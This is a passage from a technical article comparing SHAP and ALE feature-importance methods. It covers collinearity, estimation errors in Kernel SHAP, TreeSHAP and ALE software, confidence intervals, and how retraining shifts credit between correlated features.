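
In the bicycle data, the working-day indicator ranked fifth by ALE importance but second by total effect. Zhu and Apley found that it ranked fourth by SHAP. The neural network had a cross-validated R² of about 0.93 for rentals over 17,333 hours.

| Feature | ALE importance (rank) | ALE total effect (rank) | Marginal SHAP (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1.233 (1) | 1.983 (1) | 1.269 (1) |
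| Working day | 0.090 (5) | 0.561 (2) | 0.240 (4) |
| Feeling temperature | 0.262 (2) | 0.363 (3) | 0.245 (3) |
| Quarter | 0.261 (3) | 0.287 (4) | 0.281 (2) |
| Holiday | 0.025 (10) | 0.268 (5) | 0.058 (9) |
| Weather situation | 0.061 (8) | 0.074 (10) | 0.118 (6) |

The scores for working day fit the pattern in the product example, with the SHAP score between the two ALE scores. The scores for weather situation don't, because its SHAP score is higher than its total-effect score. The way SHAP divides interactions among features can't explain this. Correlation and extrapolation may contribute, but the true function is unknown.

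Over all ten features, Spearman's rank correlation is about 0.92 between SHAP and ALE importance, about 0.75 between SHAP and the total-effect score, and about 0.7 between the two ALE scores. An analyst who reports that "ALE disagrees with SHAP" should therefore say which ALE score they used.

### Independent comparisons

Zhu and Apley have an interest in the outcome, since Apley introduced ALE and the path-based scores are their own. Their standard of truth also assumes that importance scores should have additive recovery, though they acknowledge that some of the properties they want are debatable. This assumption counts against conditional SHAP, which they left out of the numerical experiments because they consider it unsuitable as an importance measure. It does not favour ALE over exact marginal SHAP, which also has additive recovery.

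Borgonovo and colleagues used a different standard to judge two other scores based on ALE's small steps. Their test case was Hooker and Mentch's function of ten features, in which two features, each with a coefficient of 1, have a correlation of 0.9. They based a feature's true importance on how much the output still varies once all the other features are known. Under this definition, the correlation lowers the importance of each of those two features from 0.167 to 0.033. An uncorrelated feature with half the coefficient scores 0.044, so it ranks higher.

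The score that averaged squared changes in output ranked the features poorly by this standard. The score that averaged squared slopes gave correlated features the same importance as independent features with the same coefficient. Giving them equal importance is wrong if importance means information that no other feature provides, but additive recovery requires it. For a linear model, the slope-based score is the squared ALE importance divided by the variance of the outcome, so the result applies to ordinary ALE rankings too.

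Selbæk and Hammer tested whether an explanation could be used to rebuild a model's predictions, which meant they didn't have to choose a true importance for each feature. For SHAP, they averaged each feature's SHAP values within 20 bins to form a curve. They then added up all the features' curves and compared the totals with the model's predictions on new cases. They did the same with ALE curves, using 13 real datasets and four kinds of model.

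SHAP did better, with an average R² of 0.798 against 0.713 for ALE. In simulations with independent features, the two were indistinguishable. For tree models, the marginal and tree-path dependent versions of SHAP differed by less than 0.001 in R². Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found a large change in rank, but R² averaged over whole curves could hide a change in one feature.

Most of SHAP's lead disappeared when Selbæk and Hammer let a regression rescale each curve before adding the curves up. The scores were then 0.823 for SHAP and 0.806 for ALE. The shapes of the ALE curves were therefore nearly as informative as those of the SHAP curves, but their sizes were less suitable for rebuilding predictions. Those sizes determine ALE importance, and so affect the ranking.

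However, the curve size that best rebuilds predictions can differ from the size of the feature's own effect. For f = X₁X₂ with correlated features, the ALE and averaged SHAP curves are identical, so this test would score the methods equally even though their importances differ. A regression can also enlarge one feature's curve to make up for what is missing from a correlated feature's curve. The results are good evidence that SHAP curves carry more information about predictions on real data, but they do not establish which method ranks collinear features correctly.

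## Estimation errors in SHAP and ALE software

SHAP and ALE software usually estimates the target quantity. Some estimation errors shrink with more cases or computing time, but others come from the software's settings and remain however much data the analyst has.

### Sampling coalitions in Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating SHAP values for any model. For each prediction, it takes a sample of coalitions, estimates v for each, and fits a linear regression to the results. The inputs to this regression are indicators, equal to 1 for known features and 0 for unknown ones, and its coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. A coalition of s out of d features has the weight

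(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. If the regression includes every coalition, these weights make its coefficients exact Shapley values. Collinearity in the data doesn't make the coefficients unstable, because the inputs are indicators, not feature values.

By default, the Python package SHAP evaluates 2d + 2,048 coalitions per prediction for d features. For the 30 features of the Wisconsin data, that is 2,108 out of more than a billion. Since version 0.47, it also keeps by default only the ten features that seem most important for each prediction. The other 20 get a value of zero, so a feature that often just misses the top ten can get a much lower importance than a nearly equal one that usually makes it.

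Random errors don't cancel out in an importance score, because the score squares the SHAP values or takes their absolute values. Suppose feature A's true SHAP value is 0.3 in every case, and sampling adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its estimated root mean square is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. A therefore ranks above feature B, whose SHAP value is 0.4 in every case and is estimated without error.

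The R package kernelshap uses every coalition for models with up to eight features and a partly exact method for models with more. Its results for the smaller models therefore have no coalition-sampling error, but they still depend on the background data.

### The choice and size of the background data

Marginal SHAP is defined as an average over all cases, but software fills in unknown features from a smaller set of cases called the background data. The SHAP package's component for tabular data keeps at most 100 background rows by default and draws a random subset if the user supplies more. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, the package has logged a message when this happens, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026).

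A background sample of 100 rows is usually enough to rank the features of a linear model by SHAP. In such a model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the background mean. With 100 rows, that mean is typically off by about 0.1 standard deviations, which raises the feature's root mean square SHAP value by only about 0.5%.

Background size matters more when the model makes odd predictions outside the data region. In the earlier model that added 10 in an empty corner, 15.9% of cases had x₂ below −1, so the average output rose by 1.59 when only a high x₁ was known. In a random background of 100 rows, that percentage has a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so the increase would often be below 1.3 or above 1.9.

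For larger problems, the SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference value or a clustered summary of the background data. This can change the quantity SHAP estimates. If the only background row in the corner example is the average case, x₁ = x₂ = 0, filling in a missing value never produces an input in the corner. The two features then tie, as they do in ALE. With 1,000 random rows, X₁ would again rank first.

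### The two modes of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP's interventional mode computes marginal SHAP from background data, while its path-dependent mode uses the counts of training cases recorded in the trees. At a split on a known feature, the path-dependent mode follows the branch that the case would take. At a split on an unknown feature, it averages the branches, weighting each branch by its share of the training cases. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes this rule and calls the shares branch probabilities.

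For example, suppose a small tree has two features, X₁ and X₂, that are each 0 or 1, and it outputs 10 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Of 100 training cases, 45 have both features equal to 1, 45 have both equal to 0, and each of the two mixed combinations occurs in five. The tree splits on X₁ first, and splits on X₂ only when X₁ = 1. The table shows the explanation for a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| | Path-dependent | Marginal | Conditional |
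|---|---|---|---|
| v, nothing known | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| v, X₁ known | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| v, X₂ known | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| v, both known | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SHAP value of X₁ | 4.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| SHAP value of X₂ | 0.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

When only X₁ is known, the calculation follows the branch for X₁ = 1 to the split on X₂. The counts there come only from cases with x₁ = 1, 90% of which have x₂ = 1, so v is 9, the conditional value. When only X₂ is known, the first split sends half the weight down each branch, although 90% of cases with x₂ = 1 also have x₁ = 1. This gives 5, the marginal value. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the "path dependency problem", in which the calculation implicitly treats the splitting feature as independent of the others.

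Over all 100 cases, the mean absolute path-dependent value is 3.5 for X₁ and 1.7 for X₂. If the tree splits on X₂ first, it computes the same function, but the two scores swap. Since the function and the data are symmetric in the two features, any method that uses only the function and the data must score them equally, as marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and ALE do. More training data would not remove the difference, because the counts already match the true probabilities.

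Two papers prove the same point with other trees. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, two trees compute the same function but rank two features differently throughout one region of the inputs. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), a feature's path-dependent SHAP value is positive in one tree and negative in another that makes identical predictions. A forest with equal numbers of the two small trees above would restore the tie, but a learning algorithm that usually splits on the slightly stronger feature first would not produce that balance.

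By default, TreeSHAP in the package SHAP uses the interventional (marginal) mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. The marginal version is therefore not always the default, although the description in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* might suggest that it is. Another Python package, shapiq, defaults to the path-dependent mode.

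SHAP and ALE may also rank features differently just because they are applied to different outputs of the same model. For a yes-or-no classifier built with XGBoost, a common boosted-tree program, SHAP explains the log odds by default, while ALE curves may be computed from the predicted probabilities.

### Estimating conditional SHAP

Some conditional SHAP estimators model the distribution of the features and sample the unknown ones from it. Others train a regression to predict the model's output from the known features alone, often a separate one for each coalition.

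*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* compares both kinds with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It takes a new dataset as input and makes predictions without further training, so running a separate regression for every coalition is practical.

The table shows results for two real datasets. The abalone data has seven features with an average absolute correlation of 0.89, and the model is a smooth regression. The wine data has 11 features with an average correlation of 0.20, and the model is a random forest.

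| Estimator | How it works | Abalone, error | Abalone, time | Wine, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Ignores the known features when filling in the rest | 8.679 | 1.4 minutes | 0.145 |
| Gaussian | Assumes that the features are jointly normal | 1.349 | 3.7 minutes | 0.118 |
| Gaussian copula | Assumes normal dependence but keeps each feature's own distribution | 1.223 | 15 minutes | 0.107 |
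| Conditional inference trees | Draw unknown features from groups of similar cases | 1.393 | 7.7 minutes | 0.102 |
| Generative neural network (VAEAC) | Learns to generate the unknown features | 1.182 | 2.6 hours | 0.093 |
| Linear regressions | One for each coalition | 1.684 | 0.3 seconds | 0.146 |
| Random forests | One for each coalition | 1.239 | 1.2 hours | 0.071 |
| TabPFN, version 2 | One run for each coalition | 1.135 | 1.9 minutes | 0.144 |

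The error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated v. It can't reach zero, because a few known features don't fully determine the prediction, but for a given dataset a lower error means a better estimate of v. The times are not strictly comparable, since TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on ordinary processors.

On the abalone data, every conditional method was far better than ignoring the dependence, and TabPFN was the most accurate and one of the fastest. The paper describes TabPFN as only slightly worse than tree-based methods when the model is not smooth. But on the wine data, the TabPFN versions scored between 0.129 and 0.145, worse than the 0.071 for random forests, and some were no better than ignoring the dependence. The random forests took more than nine hours, while TabPFN took less than half an hour. The paper repeats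 earlier advice to choose a regression similar to the model being explained, and the wine results support it.

The paper also reports a simulation with eight normally distributed features, whose exact SHAP values can be calculated. The Gaussian and copula methods did best because their assumption about the distribution was correct. They were notably less accurate when the features followed a different distribution.

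More computation does not always reduce estimation error. On data from 442 diabetes patients, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) found that training the generative network 100 times as long raised the total time from 11 to 53 minutes but hardly changed the error. The Gaussian method was about as accurate and took less than three minutes.

### How errors in the estimated dependence move credit

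The formula for a linear model with two correlated features shows where the credit goes. If the true correlation is ρ but the software uses an estimate r, the conditional SHAP value of X₁ is wrong by

[(r − ρ)/2] × (b₂x₁ − b₁x₂).

The value of X₂ is wrong by the same amount in the other direction. Efficiency still holds, so checking that the SHAP values add up to the prediction would not reveal the error.

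Such an error can change a ranking. In the earlier model X₁ + 0.4X₃, exact conditional SHAP ranked the unused feature X₂ above X₃, with scores of 0.45 and 0.40. If the software estimates the correlation between X₁ and X₂ as 0.75 instead of 0.9, the score of X₂ falls to 0.375, below that of X₃.

Some methods deliberately lower the estimated correlations to make them more stable. *Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi et al., 2026) does this with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. By default, it also replaces unknown features with their conditional means instead of drawing from their conditional distribution. This causes no error for a linear model but can for a nonlinear one. If f = X₁² and only X₂ is known, the correct average is ρ²x₂² + 1 − ρ², but filling in the mean gives ρ²x₂².

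El Hamdi and colleagues report that their estimates agree closely with Kernel SHAP. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because standard Kernel SHAP estimates marginal values, and a conditional method should differ from it when features are strongly correlated.

### Four sources of error in an ALE curve

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compare an estimated ALE curve with the curve for the true function behind the data. They divide the error into four parts:

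- Model bias: the learning method produces curves that are wrong on average over many training sets.
- Model variance: a new training set gives a different model, and so a different curve.
- Estimation bias: for a fixed model, the estimated curve is wrong on average, for example because the bins are too wide or some are empty.
- Estimation variance: for a fixed model, the estimated curve changes with the cases used to compute it.

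When SHAP and ALE describe the same fixed model, only estimation bias and estimation variance are estimation errors, because the other two errors concern how well that model matches the truth.

#### Wide and narrow bins

Wide bins reintroduce extrapolation because ALE moves each case to both edges of its bin. The earlier model follows x₁ + 2x₂ but adds 5 when x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 2. With a correlation of 0.9 between the features and five bins, the top bin for X₁ runs from 0.84 to the largest value, say 3.1. ALE moves a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1 to x₁ = 3.1, which adds the extra 5. This happens to about 42% of the cases in the bin, so the curve rises by 2.1 too much. With 50 bins, the excess is about 0.08.

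Narrow bins hold fewer cases, so each bin's average is noisier, and these errors accumulate along the curve. If n cases are split equally among K bins, the variance of a bin's average is K/n times the variance of the differences within the bin. Those differences vary only if the feature interacts with others in the model, so a single case per bin is enough for a feature without interactions.

How much noise narrow bins add also depends on whether the function is smooth. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and there are 1,000 cases. If f = X₁X₂, the differences in prediction across each bin shrink as the bins get narrower, which offsets the smaller number of cases per bin. The total rise of the ALE curve has a standard deviation of about 0.009 with any number of bins. If f instead jumps from 0 to 1 where x₁ exceeds x₂, the variance of the total rise is (K − 1)/n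 for K bins and n cases. The standard deviation is 0.09 with 10 bins and 0.31 with 100, for a curve whose true rise is 1. Tree-based models have many such jumps, so their ALE curves are more sensitive to narrow bins.

#### Training data, holdout data and cross-validation

Heiß and colleagues measured these errors in simulations with three known functions. One was x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, where X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.9. They used 1,250 or 10,000 cases, and modeled them with boosted trees and with an additive model with pairwise interactions. They tuned one version of each model to predict well and set up another to overfit, that is, to fit the noise in its training data. They repeated each combination 30 times.

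They computed the ALE curves in three ways. The first used all the cases both to train the model and to compute the curve. The second trained the model on 80% of the cases and computed the curve from the other 20%, the holdout data. The third, cross-validation, repeated the second five times, training on a different 80% each time, and averaged the five curves.

For the tuned boosted trees and 1,250 cases, the average squared error of the ALE curve for X₁ in the correlated example was 0.016 with training data, 0.047 with holdout data and 0.032 with cross-validation. The smaller number of holdout cases increased the error more than any bias from reusing the training data. Such bias is possible in theory, but the simulations showed no sign that it mattered, even for the overfitted models.

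A variance breakdown for another of the functions shows why. The feature has an interaction, and the model is again tuned boosted trees with 1,250 cases.

| Cases used for the ALE curve | Model variance | Estimation variance |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Holdout data | 0.020 | 0.074 |
| Cross-validation | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The holdout set had 250 cases for about 100 bins, or two to three per bin. Partial dependence averages over all 250 cases at every point, and its estimation variance on the same data was only about 0.004. Fewer bins would probably have narrowed the gap between training and holdout data for ALE, but Heiß and colleagues did not vary the number of bins in this comparison. They also used the same bins for the true and estimated curves, so their results don't include the bias from wide bins.

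Heiß and colleagues recommend training data or cross-validation for ALE. Cross-validation is less suitable for comparing ALE with SHAP on one model, because it averages curves from five other models. The finding about training data also may not apply to SHAP, because earlier research found that SHAP can be biased when computed on training data.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how much an estimate would vary if the analyst repeated part of the procedure, so its meaning depends on which part. For ALE, a common method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original rows, with replacement, and recomputes the curve for each. Okoli distinguishes the data-only bootstrap, which keeps the model fixed, from the model bootstrap, which also retrains the model on each sample. Intervals from both cover estimation variance, but only those from the model bootstrap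 include model variance.

The bins must stay the same in every bootstrap sample, or the curves can't be combined. Packages such as scikit-explain therefore set the bins from the full dataset. ALEPython, an older Python package, computes each curve from 10% of the rows by default. These curves vary roughly three times as much as curves from the full dataset, so without a correction the intervals are too wide.

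Another package, PyALE, uses intervals from the t distribution. Okoli objects that nothing justifies this distribution for ALE values. The objection is strongest for small bins, because the average of many individual differences is approximately normal whatever their distribution.

#### Intervals for conditional Shapley importance

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* introduces intervals for a score that uses Shapley's rule to divide the variance of the predictions among the features. This score differs from the usual mean absolute SHAP value. The method estimates the features' dependence on one part of the data, computes each case's contribution to the score on another part, and calculates a standard error from the spread of those contributions.

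A 95% interval should contain the true score in about 95% of repeated studies. With 500 cases and five independent features, the measured share, called coverage, was 91% to 96%. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% and 68% for those two, but was 97% for an independent feature. In another test at the same correlation, coverage for X₁ got worse as the sample grew.

The paper attributes this to conditional distributions that become nearly degenerate when features are almost collinear. A simpler explanation is that the estimator used only 30 random feature orders, so by chance X₁ could come before X₂ in noticeably more or fewer than half of them. For the function used, 2X₁ + X₂ + X₃, X₁ accounts for 8.41 of the variance if it comes before X₂ but only 0.76 if it comes after. The exact score, 4.585, is the average of the two, so an uneven split would shift the estimate.

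If all cases in a part of the data share the same 30 orders, as the paper's formula suggests, this error doesn't shrink with more cases, and the standard error doesn't include it. With a separate set of orders for each of the three parts, its standard deviation would be 0.40. Combining this with the reported standard errors gives a value close to the observed variation.

| Cases | Reported standard error | Combined with 0.40 | Observed standard deviation | Coverage for X₁ |
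|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 46% |

If this explanation is right, using all 32 coalitions of the five features would largely fix the intervals. The paper instead recommends scoring collinear features as a group or estimating the standard error with a bootstrap. The error also matters for ranking, because an order that raises X₁'s score lowers X₂'s by the same amount. The error in the difference between their scores is then twice the error in either score, so deciding which feature ranks higher requires an interval for the difference.

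An incorrect model of the dependence can lower coverage too. In the paper, coverage fell to 80% and 88% when a Gaussian copula was fitted to two features whose low values were more closely linked than their high values. The average score was 0.11 too low for one feature and 0.09 too high for the other, although sampling the orders may account for part of this.

An interval can be accurate even if it estimates the wrong quantity. In another simulation, the function was 2X₁ + X₃, and the unused feature X₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. The exact score of X₂ was 1.28 with the conditional value function and 0 with the marginal one. Across 60 simulated studies, the marginal interval excluded zero in 5%. The conditional interval excluded zero in all 60, so an analyst who took that as proof that the model uses X₂ would be wrong every time. With more data, the conditional interval would narrow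 around 1.28 and the marginal interval around 0.

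## How retraining moves credit between correlated features

Retraining produces a new function, so credit can move from one collinear feature to another even with exact SHAP and ALE scores.

### Models that predict alike

Like the earlier models of radius and perimeter, the models X₁, X₂ and (X₁ + X₂)/2 make identical predictions if X₁ and X₂ are always equal. With standard normal features, root-mean-square marginal SHAP and ALE importance both give X₁ and X₂ scores of 1 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 1 in the second, and 0.5 each in the third. A SHAP ranking of the features in the first model would therefore be the reverse of an ALE ranking in the second, although the two methods give the same scores for each model.

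*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a set of near-equivalent models using a reference model and a tolerance ε. The set contains every model whose expected loss, or average prediction error, is at most ε above that of the reference.

The size of this set depends on the correlation. Let the outcome be (X₁ + X₂)/2 plus noise, and consider models of the form wX₁ + (1 − w)X₂. The best of them has w = 0.5, and the mean squared error of any other is higher by

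2(1 − ρ)(w − 0.5)².

The table shows which weights stay within a tolerance of 0.002, about 0.2% of the variance that the features explain.

| Correlation ρ | Weight on X₁ |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| 0.999 | −0.50 to 1.50 |

Because the two features are equally useful here, any tolerance above zero allows some models that rank X₁ first and others that rank X₂ first. If the true weights were 0.6 and 0.4, the same tolerance would barely allow a tie at a correlation of 0.9 but would allow clear reversals at 0.99.

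### How learning algorithms divide the weight

Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. If X₁ and X₂ are identical and their coefficients must add up to 1, the sum of squares is 1 when one coefficient is 1 and the other is 0, and 0.5 when both are 0.5, so ridge regression gives them equal coefficients.

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 1 for both choices, so with identical features the result depends on software details such as column order. With merely similar features, the lasso often keeps whichever fits the training sample slightly better. However, if two features are equally useful and have a correlation of 0.9, a lasso with unlimited data gives them equal coefficients, because its objective has a single minimum and is symmetric in the two features. In their work on ranking stability, Caraker and colleagues therefore go too far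 in assuming that the lasso always keeps exactly one feature from a correlated group, at any correlation above zero.

A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the cases, usually with a random choice of features at each split. Some trees rely on X₁ and others on X₂, so averaging the trees spreads the credit between the two features. For equally useful features, Caraker and colleagues estimate that the ratio of the larger score to the smaller exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of trees. But all the samples come from one training set. If X₁ is slightly more predictive in that set by chance, most of the samples will share that difference, and adding trees will not remove it.

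Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods*, show how much SHAP's ranking can depend on the choice of algorithm. They trained five kinds of classifier to predict sex from nine heart measurements, most of them strongly correlated, in 2,000 people. All five were about 84% accurate, and SHAP ranked the mass of the left ventricle first in each. But the volume of the right ventricle after a contraction ranked second for the decision tree and the random forest, and eighth for logistic regression and the support vector classifier. Salih and colleagues then replaced the measurements with four uncorrelated combinations of them, and four of the five classifiers gave identical rankings. This suggests that correlation caused some of the disagreement, although four items are also easier to rank consistently than nine.

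Rankings can also differ between models of the same kind. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks in groups of 100, changing one source of randomness at a time. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally produced less agreement about the most important features than changing the order of the training cases or which units were randomly switched off during training. They used four attribution methods, none of which was SHAP or ALE.

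### Boosting, one tree at a time

Gradient boosting trains trees in sequence. Each tree fits the residual, the part of the outcome that earlier trees have not explained, and the model adds a small fraction of that tree's prediction. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this process creates a first-mover bias, an advantage for whichever correlated feature the first tree uses. In their account, a first split on A removes part of the signal that A and B share. Both features are then less useful to the next tree, but A keeps a slight lead, which grows over hundreds of trees.

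The simplest example replaces the trees with one-feature regressions and adds a tenth of the fitted regression at each step. The outcome is A plus noise, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with A. A feature's gain is the reduction in squared error from a full regression on that feature. The gains for A and B are 1 and 0.81 at the first step and 0.81 and 0.66 at the second, so the procedure uses A both times. The ratio of the gains is 1.23 at both steps, so using A first did not increase its lead over B.

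In a fairer test, the features are equally useful. The outcome is (A + B)/2 plus noise, and the correlation and step size are the same as before. At each step, the procedure uses the feature that has the larger covariance with the residual.

| Step | Covariance with A | Covariance with B | Feature used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.950 | A, by chance |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.865 | B |
| 3 | 0.777 | 0.778 | B |
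| 4 | 0.707 | 0.700 | A |

Using A reduces A's covariance with the residual more than B's, so the advantage passes to B. After four steps, the weights are 0.166 on A and 0.164 on B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this example produces no concentration. They attribute the effect in real boosted trees to three things the example omits: threshold splits, several levels of splits in one tree, and the random restriction of each tree to some of the features.

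Their direct evidence comes from groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the top feature's share of its group's SHAP importance rose steadily. The share stayed flat when they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees. This shows that long training sequences concentrate credit, but not that the first split causes it. Later trees also fit noise, including chance differences between correlated features, which could concentrate credit even if the first split had no effect.

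### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which works in five stages:

1. Train 200 boosted-tree models with randomly chosen settings, letting each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features.
2. Keep the models whose validation scores are close to the best.
3. Select up to 30 of these that differ most in how they use the features.
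4. Compute marginal SHAP values for each selected model on the same cases, and average them case by case.
5. Measure how much each feature's values vary between the models.

To test this, they simulated 5,000 cases with 50 features in ten groups of five. The outcome was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the features within a group were equally important. They repeated the procedure 50 times with fresh data and measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between the rankings. The table gives the results for a within-group correlation of 0.9.

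| Models explained | Stability | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.958 | 0.613 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.938 | 0.733 |
| Average of 30 models with different seeds | 0.977 | 0.576 |
| DASH | 0.977 | 0.591 |

Averaging over models that differed only in their seed worked as well as DASH, so the elaborate selection of models did not produce the gain in stability. Caraker and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from training the models independently.

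The very large model's result is weaker evidence of first-mover bias. Its prediction error was much higher, so it was not a near-equivalent model, and overfitting could explain its unstable rankings. Even when the features were uncorrelated, its stability score was 0.955, compared with 0.972 for the tuned model. That gap of 0.017 is nearly as large as the 0.020 gap at a correlation of 0.9.

Two rankings that put the ten groups in the right order but shuffled the features within each group at random would have an expected Spearman correlation of 0.990. The lower scores in the table therefore mean that features also moved past members of other groups. The methods differ more in how much the top five features overlap between runs. The overlap is 0.92 for seed averaging and 0.86 for DASH, but about 0.55 for the best tuned model and 0.43 for the very large one.

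Averaging over models does not remove the effect of the training data. In a separate experiment, Caraker and colleagues combined seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds. For the best tuned model, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in importance and the data for 38%. For DASH, the figures were 16% and 74%.

In a test on the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, where 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9 in absolute value, the data split stayed fixed and only the seeds changed. Stability was 0.376 for the best of 30 tuned models, 0.862 for seed averaging and 0.925 for DASH. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 lowered stability to 0.339. A random forest reached 0.922 without DASH, presumably because it already averages separately trained trees.

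*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that stability analyses often rerun the whole procedure, which mixes differences between models with randomness in the SHAP calculation. In their study of the impossibility theorem, Caraker and colleagues separated the two for neural networks on the Wisconsin data. They called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. Of the 435 pairs, 47 were unstable across 20 runs of Kernel SHAP on one fixed network, and 380 were unstable across 20 different networks.

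The choice of training and test cases also affects how many pairs are unstable. In the main experiment on boosted trees, each seed also changed this split, and 162 pairs were unstable. With the split fixed, only 102 were. XGBoost gave the same ranking for every seed when its random sampling of rows and columns was turned off.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a hospital deploys a model that uses only X₁, while half of its near-equivalent models use only X₂. The averaged SHAP values give each feature half the credit. This describes the set of models fairly, but an error in recording X₂ would not affect the hospital's predictions. Caraker and colleagues recognise this limit. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average.

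Five equally important features can appear in 120 orders, so replacing their order with a tie discards log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, of information. One argument for the tie is that this information is unreliable because the order would change with retraining. However, someone auditing the deployed model may still need the order, because it correctly describes that model.

Averaging can also give credit to a feature that has no effect on the outcome. In Caraker and colleagues' simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two features, which had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The second feature received 6.8% of the SHAP importance in the best tuned model and 8.9% under DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, its share under DASH was 17.3%.

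The result also depends on whether one takes absolute values before or after averaging. Consider the models 3X₁ − 2X₂ and 3X₂ − 2X₁, with X₁ = X₂. When both features equal 1, the SHAP values of X₁ are 3 and −2. Their average is 0.5, but the average of their absolute values is 2.5. Because Shapley values are additive, averaging the signed values gives the exact SHAP values of the averaged model, which here is (X₁ + X₂)/2. An organisation that deploys the averaged model can therefore use the averaged SHAP values to explain it. Averaging the absolute importances, as the theoretical work on DASH does, has no such interpretation.

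Instead of averaging, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, rank one feature above another only if every near-equivalent model agrees, and otherwise leave the pair unranked. In their example, the true function treats x₁ and x₂ identically, and the two have a correlation of 0.75. They trained five neural networks and explained a case with x₁ = x₂. Averaging the networks' SHAP values gave 3.90 for x₁ and 4.65 for x₂, whereas the true function gives about 4.54 for both. Four networks ranked x₂ first. The fifth had the second-lowest test error, so ignoring its ranking would have been hard to justify. All five ranked both x₁ and x₂ above the other two features, so the partial order keeps that ranking.

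### Why no single ranking fits every model

Caraker and colleagues prove that one ranking can't have all three of these properties when near-equivalent models order two features oppositely:

- Faithful: whenever a model gives one feature a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

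To prove this, suppose model f scores A above B and model g scores B above A. A complete ranking must put one feature first. If it puts A first, stability requires the same order for g, but faithfulness to g requires B first. If it puts B first, the same contradiction arises with f.

The theorem does not depend on correlation or on how the scores are computed. Collinearity matters because it makes models that predict well likely to rank features in opposite orders. The theorem does not rule out ranking features for a single model, since a ranking that can change with each model can be both faithful and complete. Laberge and colleagues instead give up completeness by using a partial order.

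Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unevenly boosting divides credit between equally useful features. Their formula for the ratio of the larger score to the smaller is 1/(1 − ρ²), or 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. Unlike the theorem, the formula assumes how often trees split on each feature and that importance is proportional to the number of splits. In their simulations at that correlation, the ratio of split counts was 2.0 for trees with one split, 1.3 for trees three levels deep and 2.5 for trees ten levels deep. For the deepest trees, the ratio was 2.2 even at a correlation of 0.3, so most of the imbalance in those trees did not come from strong correlation. They checked the derivation with the proof assistant Lean, which guarantees that the formula follows from the assumptions but not that the assumptions describe real trees.

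### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common such reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They examined pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, and counted a dataset as unstable if three or more of the 20 models ranked the same pair in the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

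The 68% counts every dataset with at least one unstable pair of features, even if both features are unimportant. It is not the share of rankings or feature pairs that are unreliable. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could be unstable. Instability appeared in 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features and in 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models would detect a pair with a true minority share of 10% only about a third of the time. But a pair with a true minority share of 5%, which should not count, would still reach three disagreements 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 50 such pairs and they behaved independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 98%. The survey shows that reversals are common, but it does not establish a minimum rate.

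Correlation alone is not enough to reverse the ranking of two features. In data from LendingClub, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and their order was stable.

### Retraining and ALE

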